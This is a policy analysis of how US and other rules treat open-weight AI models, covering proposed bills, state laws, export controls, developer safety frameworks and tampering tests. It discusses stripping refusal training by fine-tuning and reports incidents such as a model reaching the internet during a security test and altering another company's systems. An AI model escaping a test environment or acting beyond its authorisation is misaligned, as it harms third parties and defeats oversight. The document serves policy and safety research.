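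The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of the Commerce Department, drafted guidance for developers called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. Under this guidance, developers should work out how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, test whether attackers can get around the safeguards, and deploy the model only once they have managed the risk adequately. Publishing weights calls for particular care because developers have few ways to undo it. The second draft put more emphasis on marginal risk and on practices that open developers could follow. The guidance is voluntary, so developers can still publish weights without running the tests.

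### Support for open models, and a review that leaves them out

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was much more favorable to open weights. It described them as valuable to start-ups and researchers and useful for American influence abroad. It left the decision to publish with the developer and called for a supportive environment for open models. Some of the monitoring continued, because the plan also gave CAISI the job of evaluating leading models for national security risks.

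In 2026 the administration set up a voluntary safety review for new models. Little about it is public, but it apparently excludes both American and Chinese open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models, which also prompted the industry letter of July 2026.

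MacCarthy considers the federal review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or other intervention. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, likewise describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. If MacCarthy is right, the review covers the wrong part of the market, because it applies to developers that could withdraw a model after an accident but apparently not to those that publish their weights and can't withdraw them.

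MacCarthy cites the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test through an outside vendor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from the same testing just because its weights would be public.

Reviewers can remove a model's refusals before they test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is one reply to a common defence of the exclusion, that there is no point in reviewing safeguards anyone can remove. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. That understates the difference, since the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer.

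MacCarthy also describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus, and it answered. This shows that the model didn't refuse, but MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct, which a worst-case test would have to establish.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, may narrow the gap. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to do so and to form internal safety teams. Most of these companies have published the weights of at least some models.

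An auditor examining a company's internal controls could look at how the company decides whether to publish weights, but it is unclear whether the accord requires this. The minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027. A company can hire an auditor and form a safety team without making any release depend on a tampering test. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai is among the six companies.

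### The FRONTIER Act

According to Hashim and colleagues, all three proposals in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who has to convince whom before a release.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the original version in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations to assess developers. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) shows how such a system could treat open weights, though the revision may have changed some details.

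Under the July text, a developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model, including the results of its risk assessments. The text lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company would therefore have to report on a model again before publishing its weights, even if it had run the model safely as a hosted service.

The developer may publish this report at the same time as the weights, so officials might not read it until people are already downloading the model. The report doesn't have to include the results of fine-tuning attacks or the attack budget. Whether anyone tests the safeguards under tampering would depend largely on the verification organisations. To get the licence it needs, each organisation must submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, so the regulator could reject a plan that leaves out tampering.

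Many open developers would never need a verifier, because the duty applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that gives its models away could publish very capable weights without earning that much. The Act also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI used about a thirtieth of the Act's threshold to train gpt-oss, by the rough estimate in the previous section, so the Act would not have covered that model.

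Verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is close to the rule for release derived earlier, except that "catastrophic" covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If criminals used copies of a model without its safeguards to commit 100,000 frauds costing $20,000 each, the $2 billion in losses would not count. An earlier federal draft had no single-incident requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, although the laws in California and New York have one.

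The definition also sets a baseline by counting a model's help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". Another clause excludes information that people can find in similar form in a source other than a foundation model, so a developer couldn't use that clause to excuse dangerous instructions by pointing to a rival's model. The developer might still argue that a rival's downloadable model makes the same practical help publicly available, which would bring back the problem of a baseline that rises with every release.

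The July text's ban on false statements may be the provision that would do the most to limit exaggerated safeguard claims. A developer may not knowingly give a false impression in its report, and each day of a violation can cost up to $1 million. A company could be penalized if it called its model tamper-resistant after a weak attack failed, while knowing that a stronger one had worked. But developers may redact details of their "risk-prevention mechanisms", so the public might see the claim without the attack budget, though the regulator would receive the full version.

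Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

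Forty-five days is enough for one round of testing at the length the EU's Code suggests. The order would be most useful before publication, because afterwards it could restrict the developer but not people with private copies. The word "imminent" could be a problem because misuse may come long after a release. The bill defines it as a present or impending *risk*, so a plan to publish a dangerous model next week might qualify even if nobody expected an attack that soon, though a judge could read the definition more narrowly.

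### Approval or government testing

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe the act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. If the evidence were inconclusive, the regulator would presumably withhold approval, so the developer would bear the burden of proof.

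MONITOR also relies on independent verifiers, so an approval would be only as reliable as their tests. A verifier that tested a dangerous model without removing its refusals could report that it was safe, and the developer could then publish the weights with official permission.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Maloy said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

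Under this proposal, the government would produce much of the evidence. That could work well for open weights, because evaluators inside the company could try to retrain a nearly finished model while there was still time to change it. The standards would have to call for this test, and the evaluators would need the authority and computing power to run it. The wording of the standards would also determine what happens after a doubtful result. The developer would bear the burden of proof if it had to show that a model stays below a danger level, but the government would bear it if it could block only models shown to exceed that level.

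The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This provision fits an AI agent that breaks into the wrong company's network while doing another task. It fits tampering less well, because a criminal who strips a model's safeguards and tells it to attack a hospital intends the attack.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three proposals but worry about its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the hacking abilities of open-weight models keep trailing those of closed models by four to seven months, the public could download models as capable of hacking as today's best closed ones 11 to 14 months before those measures took effect.

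Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill. Safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would therefore lose if the evidence was unclear, which gives at least a provisional answer to the question that Amodei's July post left open. Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft.

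### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on leading models that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a report before they release or modify a frontier model. The report covers the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Developers must also describe in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased weights, but this requirement serves no purpose for a model once its weights are public.

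SB 53 requires developers to produce evidence but not to get anyone's approval, so they can release a model even if the results they report are weak or inconclusive. Developers also choose their own tests, so they can describe their refusal training without having tried to remove it. The law does make it easier for outsiders to notice when such a test is missing.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with tampering more directly. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor fine-tuned copies posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Many supporters of open models objected that this would make developers responsible for other people's changes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

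New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's disclosure law. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

The table compares the federal proposals with the two state laws. The entries on inconclusive evidence are partly interpretation.

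| Measure | Who supplies evidence before release | If it is inconclusive | Who decides whether to test tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | Developer, with an outside verifier for the largest companies | Release goes ahead | Developer or verifier |
| MONITOR | Developer, through outside verifiers | Approval probably withheld | Verifier or regulator |
| SAFE AI | Developer and government evaluators | Depends on the standards | Government |
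| SB 53 and RAISE | Developer | Release goes ahead | Developer |

The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden the main duties in these state laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could still add a tampering test. California's choices matter most for now. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect its implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

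### If publishing weights is speech

A law that required permission to publish weights would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government treated putting encryption software on the internet as an export and required a licence for it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so it is not a binding precedent. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

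People can't read model weights the way they read source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to each other. Weights are useful mainly because a computer can run them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024, partly on this ground, that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Defenders of such a right can answer that researchers do study weights and learn from them, and that publishing a model communicates a scientific result. The question seems unsettled.

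If courts treated weights as speech and a licence as censorship, the government would probably have to follow *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that approved films. The Court held that such a board could hold back a film only briefly. To ban it, the board had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly.

Under a licensing law such as MONITOR, the developer would have to convince the regulator to grant a licence, but after a refusal the government would have to sue and convince a judge. The government would lose if the evidence was inconclusive, and its burden would be heavy. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. Even if the law let a regulator refuse a licence over a 2% chance of disaster, the government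 might be unable to defend that refusal in court.

Courts might instead treat the licence as a rule about what weights do, not what they express. The government would then have to show that the rule served an important interest and didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. An appeals court took this approach in 2001, when it accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program could do. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court also allowed a permit system for events in public parks that left rejected applicants to sue, though it still required clear standards that limited officials' discretion.

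A defined tampering test would help with that last requirement. If the law blocked release only when testers with a stated budget brought a model above a stated level of ability, a judge could check whether the regulator had applied the law correctly. A judge would find this much harder under a rule against models that seem too dangerous.

FRONTIER's emergency orders, as drafted in July, would meet some of the conditions from the film case, because they expire and the Secretary has to justify them. But they can take effect before a court rules, and the developer has to ask for the hearing.

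Chinese developers could rely less on these arguments, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans who want to download Chinese models may have their own First Amendment rights, because in 1965 the Court struck down a rule that required people to request foreign political mail before the post office would deliver it.

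### What export controls can reach

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because foreigners could already download something better. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with its main requirements.

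US export rules generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. This exemption makes sense for weights that are already public, because a foreign user no longer needs an American exporter to get them. It is harder to justify before release, when a company might need a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad but not to publish them for everyone. The department could close that gap by treating publication as an export, as it once did with encryption, but it would face the free-speech argument again. The July FRONTIER text would have narrowed its options further by making emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

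Hosted models are easier to control. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two of them. Chip controls also still have some effect after weights are released, since the largest models need expensive hardware to run or retrain. But some chips get past these controls. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion.

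Export controls don't restrict weights that a foreign company publishes abroad. To limit their use in the US, the government would have to restrict what Americans download, host or use. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but argues that the government could enforce a ban on models that fail a safety test. Most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American users, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, and that governments have still used it to make the public safer.

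How well a ban would work probably depends on the size of the model. People would have trouble hiding their use of a model that needs a cloud company's servers, but nobody would notice a smaller one running on a laptop. The comparison with guns also leaves out copying, since a single file that escapes the ban can supply everyone. And the ban would do little about users in other countries, which is why MacCarthy wants an agreement with China. He suggests requiring every model to comply with US safety rules as a condition of access to the US market, and argues that exempting open models gives away that bargaining power.

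The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, partly because developers around the world now turn to Chinese models by default. A safe harbour protects a company from legal penalties if it meets certain conditions. If refusal training were enough to qualify, developers would get legal protection for a safeguard that others can remove in minutes. Requiring them to pass an outside tampering test with a published attack budget would give them a reason to produce evidence that US law does not yet require.

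## What developers show now and what they could be asked to show

Neither EU nor US law specifies how much tampering a safeguard must withstand before a developer may publish a model's weights. Developers mostly decide this themselves in safety frameworks, their published rules for testing models and deciding whether to release them.

### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all had such rules by 2025. Each company named levels of dangerous ability and promised extra protection for any model that reached one, including guarding its weights against theft. Publishing the weights would defeat that protection, so a developer can publish them only if the model is below the danger level. It therefore matters whether the developer measured the model with its safeguards on or off. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals before measuring. A developer that left its model's refusals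 in place could follow similar rules and still publish a model that becomes dangerous after a few hours of fine-tuning.

The frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also avoided firm commitments by using phrases like "may consider". A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could close much of the gap.

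These scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a vague promise.

Mistral and the Chinese laboratories were not among the twelve. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that by July 2025 Mistral had published no plan for testing dangerous abilities, only a scheme for screening users' requests, which has no effect on copies that people run themselves. Meta had a fuller framework but had not committed to publishing its assessments, and it released the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the model under that framework. Meta has since revised its framework, and Mistral will need one if it follows the EU's Code.

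### What developers report

Few developers report tampering tests. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of none before a leading open-weight release except OpenAI's for gpt-oss. They worry that without common tests, developers have a reason to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary evaluations. Developers also often don't report how much training data they filtered, so readers can't compare filters.

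According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. They may have run some privately.

Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo came out after the review by Casper and colleagues, so the review is not evidence about either model. The *GLM-5.3* download page lists results on sixteen benchmarks, three of which measure hacking ability. It has no results on how often the model refuses harmful requests or how it behaves after tampering. A policymaker can learn from the page that the model is good at hacking, but will find no evidence there that its safeguards work.

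### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Z.ai and Concordia AI have since written rules specifically for open weights. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary and covers only models near the frontier. To set a danger level, a developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what those people could make it do, and how much harm society can absorb. Under the framework, a release is unacceptable when the danger from the first three factors exceeds what society can absorb.

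The framework divides possible users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on other people's tricks and tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's. A hosted service can exclude some of these groups, but all four can download open weights. This is one reason Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend a lower danger level for open weights. They don't say how much lower, so two developers could follow the advice and set very different limits.

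After release, residual risk depends on how durable the model's safeguards are, because the developer's other controls stop working. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that an attacker may not have to collect harmful examples for fine-tuning, since some safety-trained models can be prompted to write them. They also warn that poor tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. A developer should therefore report a wider range of uncertainty for an open-weight model than for the same model behind an API.

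The developer uses the estimate of residual risk to place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Residual risk | Recommended decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies that people have modified to do harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

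Refusal training alone can't put a model in the green zone if the model would be dangerous without it, because the developer also has to assess modified copies.

The yellow zone is harder to apply. A yellow model's risk is tolerable only while the developer vets users and limits access, and publishing the weights ends both safeguards. The developer therefore shouldn't publish them just because some weeks have passed. There should first be a reason to move the model into the green zone, such as test results that show it is less capable than feared, a more durable safeguard, or better defences in society. The framework would be stronger if it required developers to publish the evidence for that change.

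The framework does require new tests after important changes, including changes to the training done after a model's initial training. For example, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and all the improvement came from further training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A group with resources like Z.ai's could presumably have made similar gains from the public copy of GLM-5.2, so the older model's score understated what such a group could do with it. Few groups have those resources, but under the framework, developers should consider them.

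### How Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. In between, it let selected security partners test the model in controlled environments. Customers could use a hosted version, but Z.ai kept the most sensitive hacking features for vetted partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons.

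The delay gave defenders a short head start. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and maintainers could begin fixing them before anyone had the new weights. But waiting can also hurt defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after guardrails had blocked leading US models from helping.

It is less clear what the two weeks of testing established. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release and states that Z.ai published the weights "only once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete". But it cites Z.ai's own statement of 14 August, which could only have announced a plan. The download page doesn't give the evaluation results or name any result that would have stopped the release. Moving from restricted access to publication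 implied that the model had gone from the yellow zone to the green one, but outsiders can't see what changed.

Better safeguards are an unlikely explanation, since researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, later bypassed them in most of their simulated attacks. Z.ai may have concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable without them. If it did, it should say so, because its argument would then rest on the model's abilities or on society's defences, and the safeguards would deserve no credit.

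According to a Chinese news report on *GLM-5.3*, the licence also requires any organisation with more than $10 billion in annual turnover to pass a security review before it offers the model as a service to others. This covers the largest cloud companies. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* estimates that the model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, so many people will depend on a hosting company. But smaller hosting companies are exempt, as is anyone who runs a private copy.

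A developer learns more from a staged release if the stages resemble what strangers will do later. Casper and colleagues suggest a stage in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers. The developer would normally block harmful training data on such a service, but here it could allow a wider range of data and watch how people try to misuse the model while it can still withdraw access. Casper and colleagues also describe split deployment, in which users hold part of the model and the developer keeps the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a small model, and nobody knows how much harder this is for a large one.

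### Proposals for stronger evidence

Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how much safety its developer has demonstrated. Most models would stay open. For a model that exceeds a danger level but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only verified researchers download the weights, much as some biomedical databases do with genetic data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights.

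With verified downloads, unlike sandboxes, one leak can make the model public. If 500 researchers each have a copy and a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. With 20 researchers, it is about 10%. Meta tried this approach with its first Llama model in early 2023, and the weights were circulating online within about a week. A policymaker should therefore treat a large programme of verified downloads as a delayed open release.

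The scheme also depends on what counts as demonstrated safety. Özcan and colleagues list TAR among the promising safeguards, although the re-test described earlier had already exposed serious weaknesses in it. In their scheme, national AI safety institutes would set the tests and danger levels, which might prevent developers from relying on such claims.

In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a law requiring large developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results when they release a more capable model, and report on their overall risk at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted reports, question the company and publish its own assessment. A government agency could fine a developer or stop further releases if the evaluator lacked enough time or access, or found a significant risk of catastrophe.

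The proposal has no separate rule for open weights, and some of it fits them poorly. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which could appear months after people have downloaded a model, so for open weights the review would have to happen before the developer publishes them. The agency would also judge models "as deployed", taking active safeguards into account. That is the right test for a hosted model. For published weights, lawmakers would need to specify that "as deployed" includes the copies people are likely to modify, or a developer could claim credit for refusals that people can remove within a day.

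American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, such as rivals who copy their models by training on their outputs. The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

This plan would make both open release and evidence before release more common, but a schedule creates pressure to pass. If an evaluator had doubts a week before the planned date, the company, its customers and perhaps the government would all want a favourable answer. The condition can work only if a doubtful result postpones the release and the company keeps its antitrust protection in the meantime.

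### What a safety case for open weights would contain

All three proposals call for evidence but don't specify how a developer should organize it. One way is a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The developer states a specific claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step instead of judging a long report as a whole.

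Safety cases for advanced AI usually argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Publishing the weights undermines the arguments from safeguards and from good behaviour, since strangers can change both. A safety case for open weights therefore has to rest mainly on what the model can't do, even after tampering, or on how little its abilities add to those already available. It would need at least the following:

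- The harm it addresses. A case about pathogens does not cover hacking.
- The adversary and the attack budget, including money, time, data and skill. Zhang recommends that developers record these before they test, as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance, so that they can't choose a weaker adversary after seeing the results.
- Results with the safeguards removed, from several methods and repeated attempts, with a curve that shows whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.
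- Access to the weights for independent testers, who need to retrain the model themselves. Access through an API is not enough.
- The baseline, which should be the best public model after the same tampering.
- The remaining uncertainty, with a safety margin and a list of attacks that nobody tried.

The last item is easy to neglect. If a case depends on five independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A case can therefore look solid at every step and still leave considerable doubt about its conclusion. Not every false claim would make the model dangerous, but the developer should explain which ones would.

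### One model, two safety cases

Alder is an invented model whose developer wants to publish the weights. The concern is that it could help someone produce a known pathogen. Before testing, the developer and the regulator agree that the adversary is a skilled team with $1 million and access to specialist data. The team might share its modified copy of Alder with less skilled people. They choose a test of practical laboratory questions and set the danger level at 60%, with a margin of five percentage points, so Alder has to score below 55%.

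The developer builds two versions of a model. One has only refusal training. For the other, the developer also filters the training data thoroughly and has outsiders test the result under tampering.

| Alder's score on the laboratory test | Refusal training only | Refusal training and filtering |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4% | 3% |
| After removal of refusals | 68% | 38% |
| With documents and web search as well | 70% | 47% |
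| After fine-tuning with the full budget as well | 72% | 51% |
| Best public model, after the same tampering | 50% | 50% |

The two versions look almost identical when tested as published, so a developer who tested only that far could make the same claim for both. The difference appears when testers remove the refusals. The version with only refusal training then already scores 68%, above the danger level, so its safety case fails and the testers could stop there. The developer can't argue that the marginal risk is low either, because the full attack takes this version 22 points beyond the best public model. The developer should keep these weights private but could still offer the model as a hosted service.

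The filtered version reaches 51%, under the limit and only one point above the best public model. Suppose the score had also levelled off, with the second half of the budget adding less than a point. Under the invented figures from the earlier section on proof, passing such a test lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 5% to about 0.6%, below the 1% limit. If the reviewers also think three more months of testing would catch only a tenth of the unsafe models that had passed so far, the benefit is too small to justify the delay, and the developer may publish.

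The approval is narrow, because with a margin of ten points instead of five, the limit would be 50% and the filtered version would fail by one point. It would also fail if its score had still been climbing when the money ran out. The developer would also need a separate safety case for hacking, where filtering would probably have made no difference. If Alder was much better at hacking than any public model, its weights should stay private regardless of the pathogen test results.

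### Cost, secrecy and evaluators

The most common complaint will probably be about cost. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trying every attack would be too expensive, because even ordinary fine-tuning involves many choices, such as how long to train and on what data. But the Alder example suggests that the cost depends on the claim. Removing a model's refusals is cheap, and if the resulting model is above the danger level, no further tests are needed. A developer needs the expensive tests only if it wants credit for a durable safeguard.

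*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that when two tests are equally effective, regulators should require the less burdensome one. To do this, regulators need to know how informative and how burdensome each test is, but researchers rarely record both. Without that information, a regulator may ask too much of a small developer or too little of a large one.

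A full account of how testers made a model dangerous could help someone repeat it, and companies also want to protect trade secrets. A developer can still publish the budgets and outcomes without the methods, and let independent evaluators see everything. Anthropic suggests that a reader of the redacted version should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone with all the information. This is a good standard, and OpenAI's account of gpt-oss would probably have failed it because the company kept its danger threshold secret.

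There is less reason to keep durability results secret for open weights than for a hosted model. Once the weights are public, anyone can test how easy the safeguards are to remove, so hiding a poor result protects the developer's reputation more than it protects the public. Other researchers can also catch a false claim, though only after the release.

Some critics think review before release works poorly for open-weight models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues that reviewers can examine a closed model as a defined product, whereas an open-weight model "begins a different life once published". This is a fair objection to testing only the published version. It is weaker against a safety case that covers what a specified adversary could turn the model into, because most later versions will come from people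 with smaller budgets than the testers had.

The shortage of qualified evaluators may be the hardest problem. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist yet. It proposes public or pooled funding, licences for evaluators, and random assignment in important cases so that companies can't pick the most lenient evaluator. Evaluators who hold unpublished weights would also need strong security, since a thief could publish the weights before anyone had decided whether the model was safe.

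Government institutes could do some of the testing. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights came out, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping build cyberattacks. If CAISI had received the weights a month earlier, it might have reported this before the release. Z.ai's own two-week delay would have been too short for such an assessment. A tampering test with a large budget would take longer, and an institute that tested every leading open-weight model this way would need more staff and computing power.
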